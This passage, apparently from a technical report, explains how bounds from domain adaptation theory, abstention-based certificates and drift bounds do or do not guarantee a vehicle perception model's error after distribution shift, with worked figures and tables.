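Suppose the pair of models whose disagreement rate differs most between the two sets disagrees on 2% of test images and 10% of field images. Half of d is then 8 points. If one model could achieve an error of 0.5% on each set, λ is at most 1%. A model with a test error of 1.8% then has a field error of at most 1.8% + 8% + 1% = 10.8%.

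The term λ accounts for concept shift. If a new law lowers the speed limit on unsigned streets, which appear in 10% of images, d is zero because the images stay the same. But no model can give the right limit for these streets under both the old law and the new one, so λ is at least 10%. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also concludes that making two sets of data look alike is not enough if no model does well on both.

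| Term | What a developer needs to measure it | Available before deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | Labelled test recordings | Yes |
| Total variation over listed conditions | Share of each condition in service | Only as a forecast |
| Total variation over images | The complete distributions of images | No |
| d | Unlabelled images from service | Only for places and seasons already recorded |
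| λ | Labelled images from service | No |

A developer with enough labelled images from service to estimate λ could measure the model's field error directly and would not need the bound.

Estimating d from a sample adds another term, which grows with the complexity of the models:

4 × √[(2v × ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m]

Here m is the number of unlabelled images from each distribution, δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails, and v is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of answers the models in H can produce. If v is one million, which is modest for a modern network, a million images from each distribution give a term of about 21, or 2,100%. Reducing the term to 10 percentage points would take about 80 billion images from each. The theorem helps explain which kinds of shift cause errors, but its bound is too loose to use in an approval file.

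### Certificates after a shift

A developer can obtain a stronger guarantee by letting the model abstain when its uncertainty is high. Priye and colleagues certify, at a chosen confidence level, that at least 90% of the answers such a model gives are correct. They then changed the data to test when the guarantee still holds. The task was to sort written requests by what the user wanted, so the figures do not apply to cameras or vehicles.

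The first change was a label shift that raised the share of requests outside the model's categories from about 6% in the original data to 30%. The table shows how three policies performed.

| Policy after the shift | Right among the answers given | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy, exact weights | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Original policy, estimated weights | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Original policy, no correction | 75.3% | Not stated |

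Exact weights restored the guarantee, but the model then declined more than half of the requests. With estimated weights, the only kind an operator would normally have, precision was below the 90% target. Declining does little harm when a person can answer instead, but a car whose perception system declined half of its images would stop constantly.

To simulate a concept shift, the researchers turned some of the model's confident, correct answers into errors while leaving the inputs unchanged. Weights based on the inputs cannot correct this, because the inputs contain no sign of the change. When 5% of those answers became wrong, new labels restored precision to 91.3%, but the model answered only 51.7% of requests. At 10%, the procedure certified nothing, even with new labels, which was probably the right outcome because the changed answers alone would use up the whole error allowance.

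When the shift was 2.5%, a monitor with labels for 5% of the traffic raised an alarm within 2,000 checks in only 11.3% of cases.

### Slow drift

Gradual changes, such as a lens cover slowly turning yellow, allow a different kind of bound. Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, considers a frozen model whose inputs drift continuously over a period T. How much its expected loss varies depends on how fast the inputs move and how sensitive the model is to movement in that direction. If the model's score changes at a constant rate v, the bound simplifies to:

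standard deviation of the loss over time ≤ β × T × v / π

The factor β converts a change in score into a change in loss. If β is 1 and the score drifts by 0.02 a year for five years, the standard deviation is at most 0.032. A developer could estimate v before approval by photographing the same scenes through covers of different ages. Landers also trained models to be less sensitive in the expected direction of drift, and on data from ageing gas sensors this worked better than reducing sensitivity in randomly chosen directions.

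The bound limits how much the loss varies around its average, so a model that performs badly throughout would also satisfy it. The bound does not cover concept shift or a sudden change such as a new camera or a firmware update.
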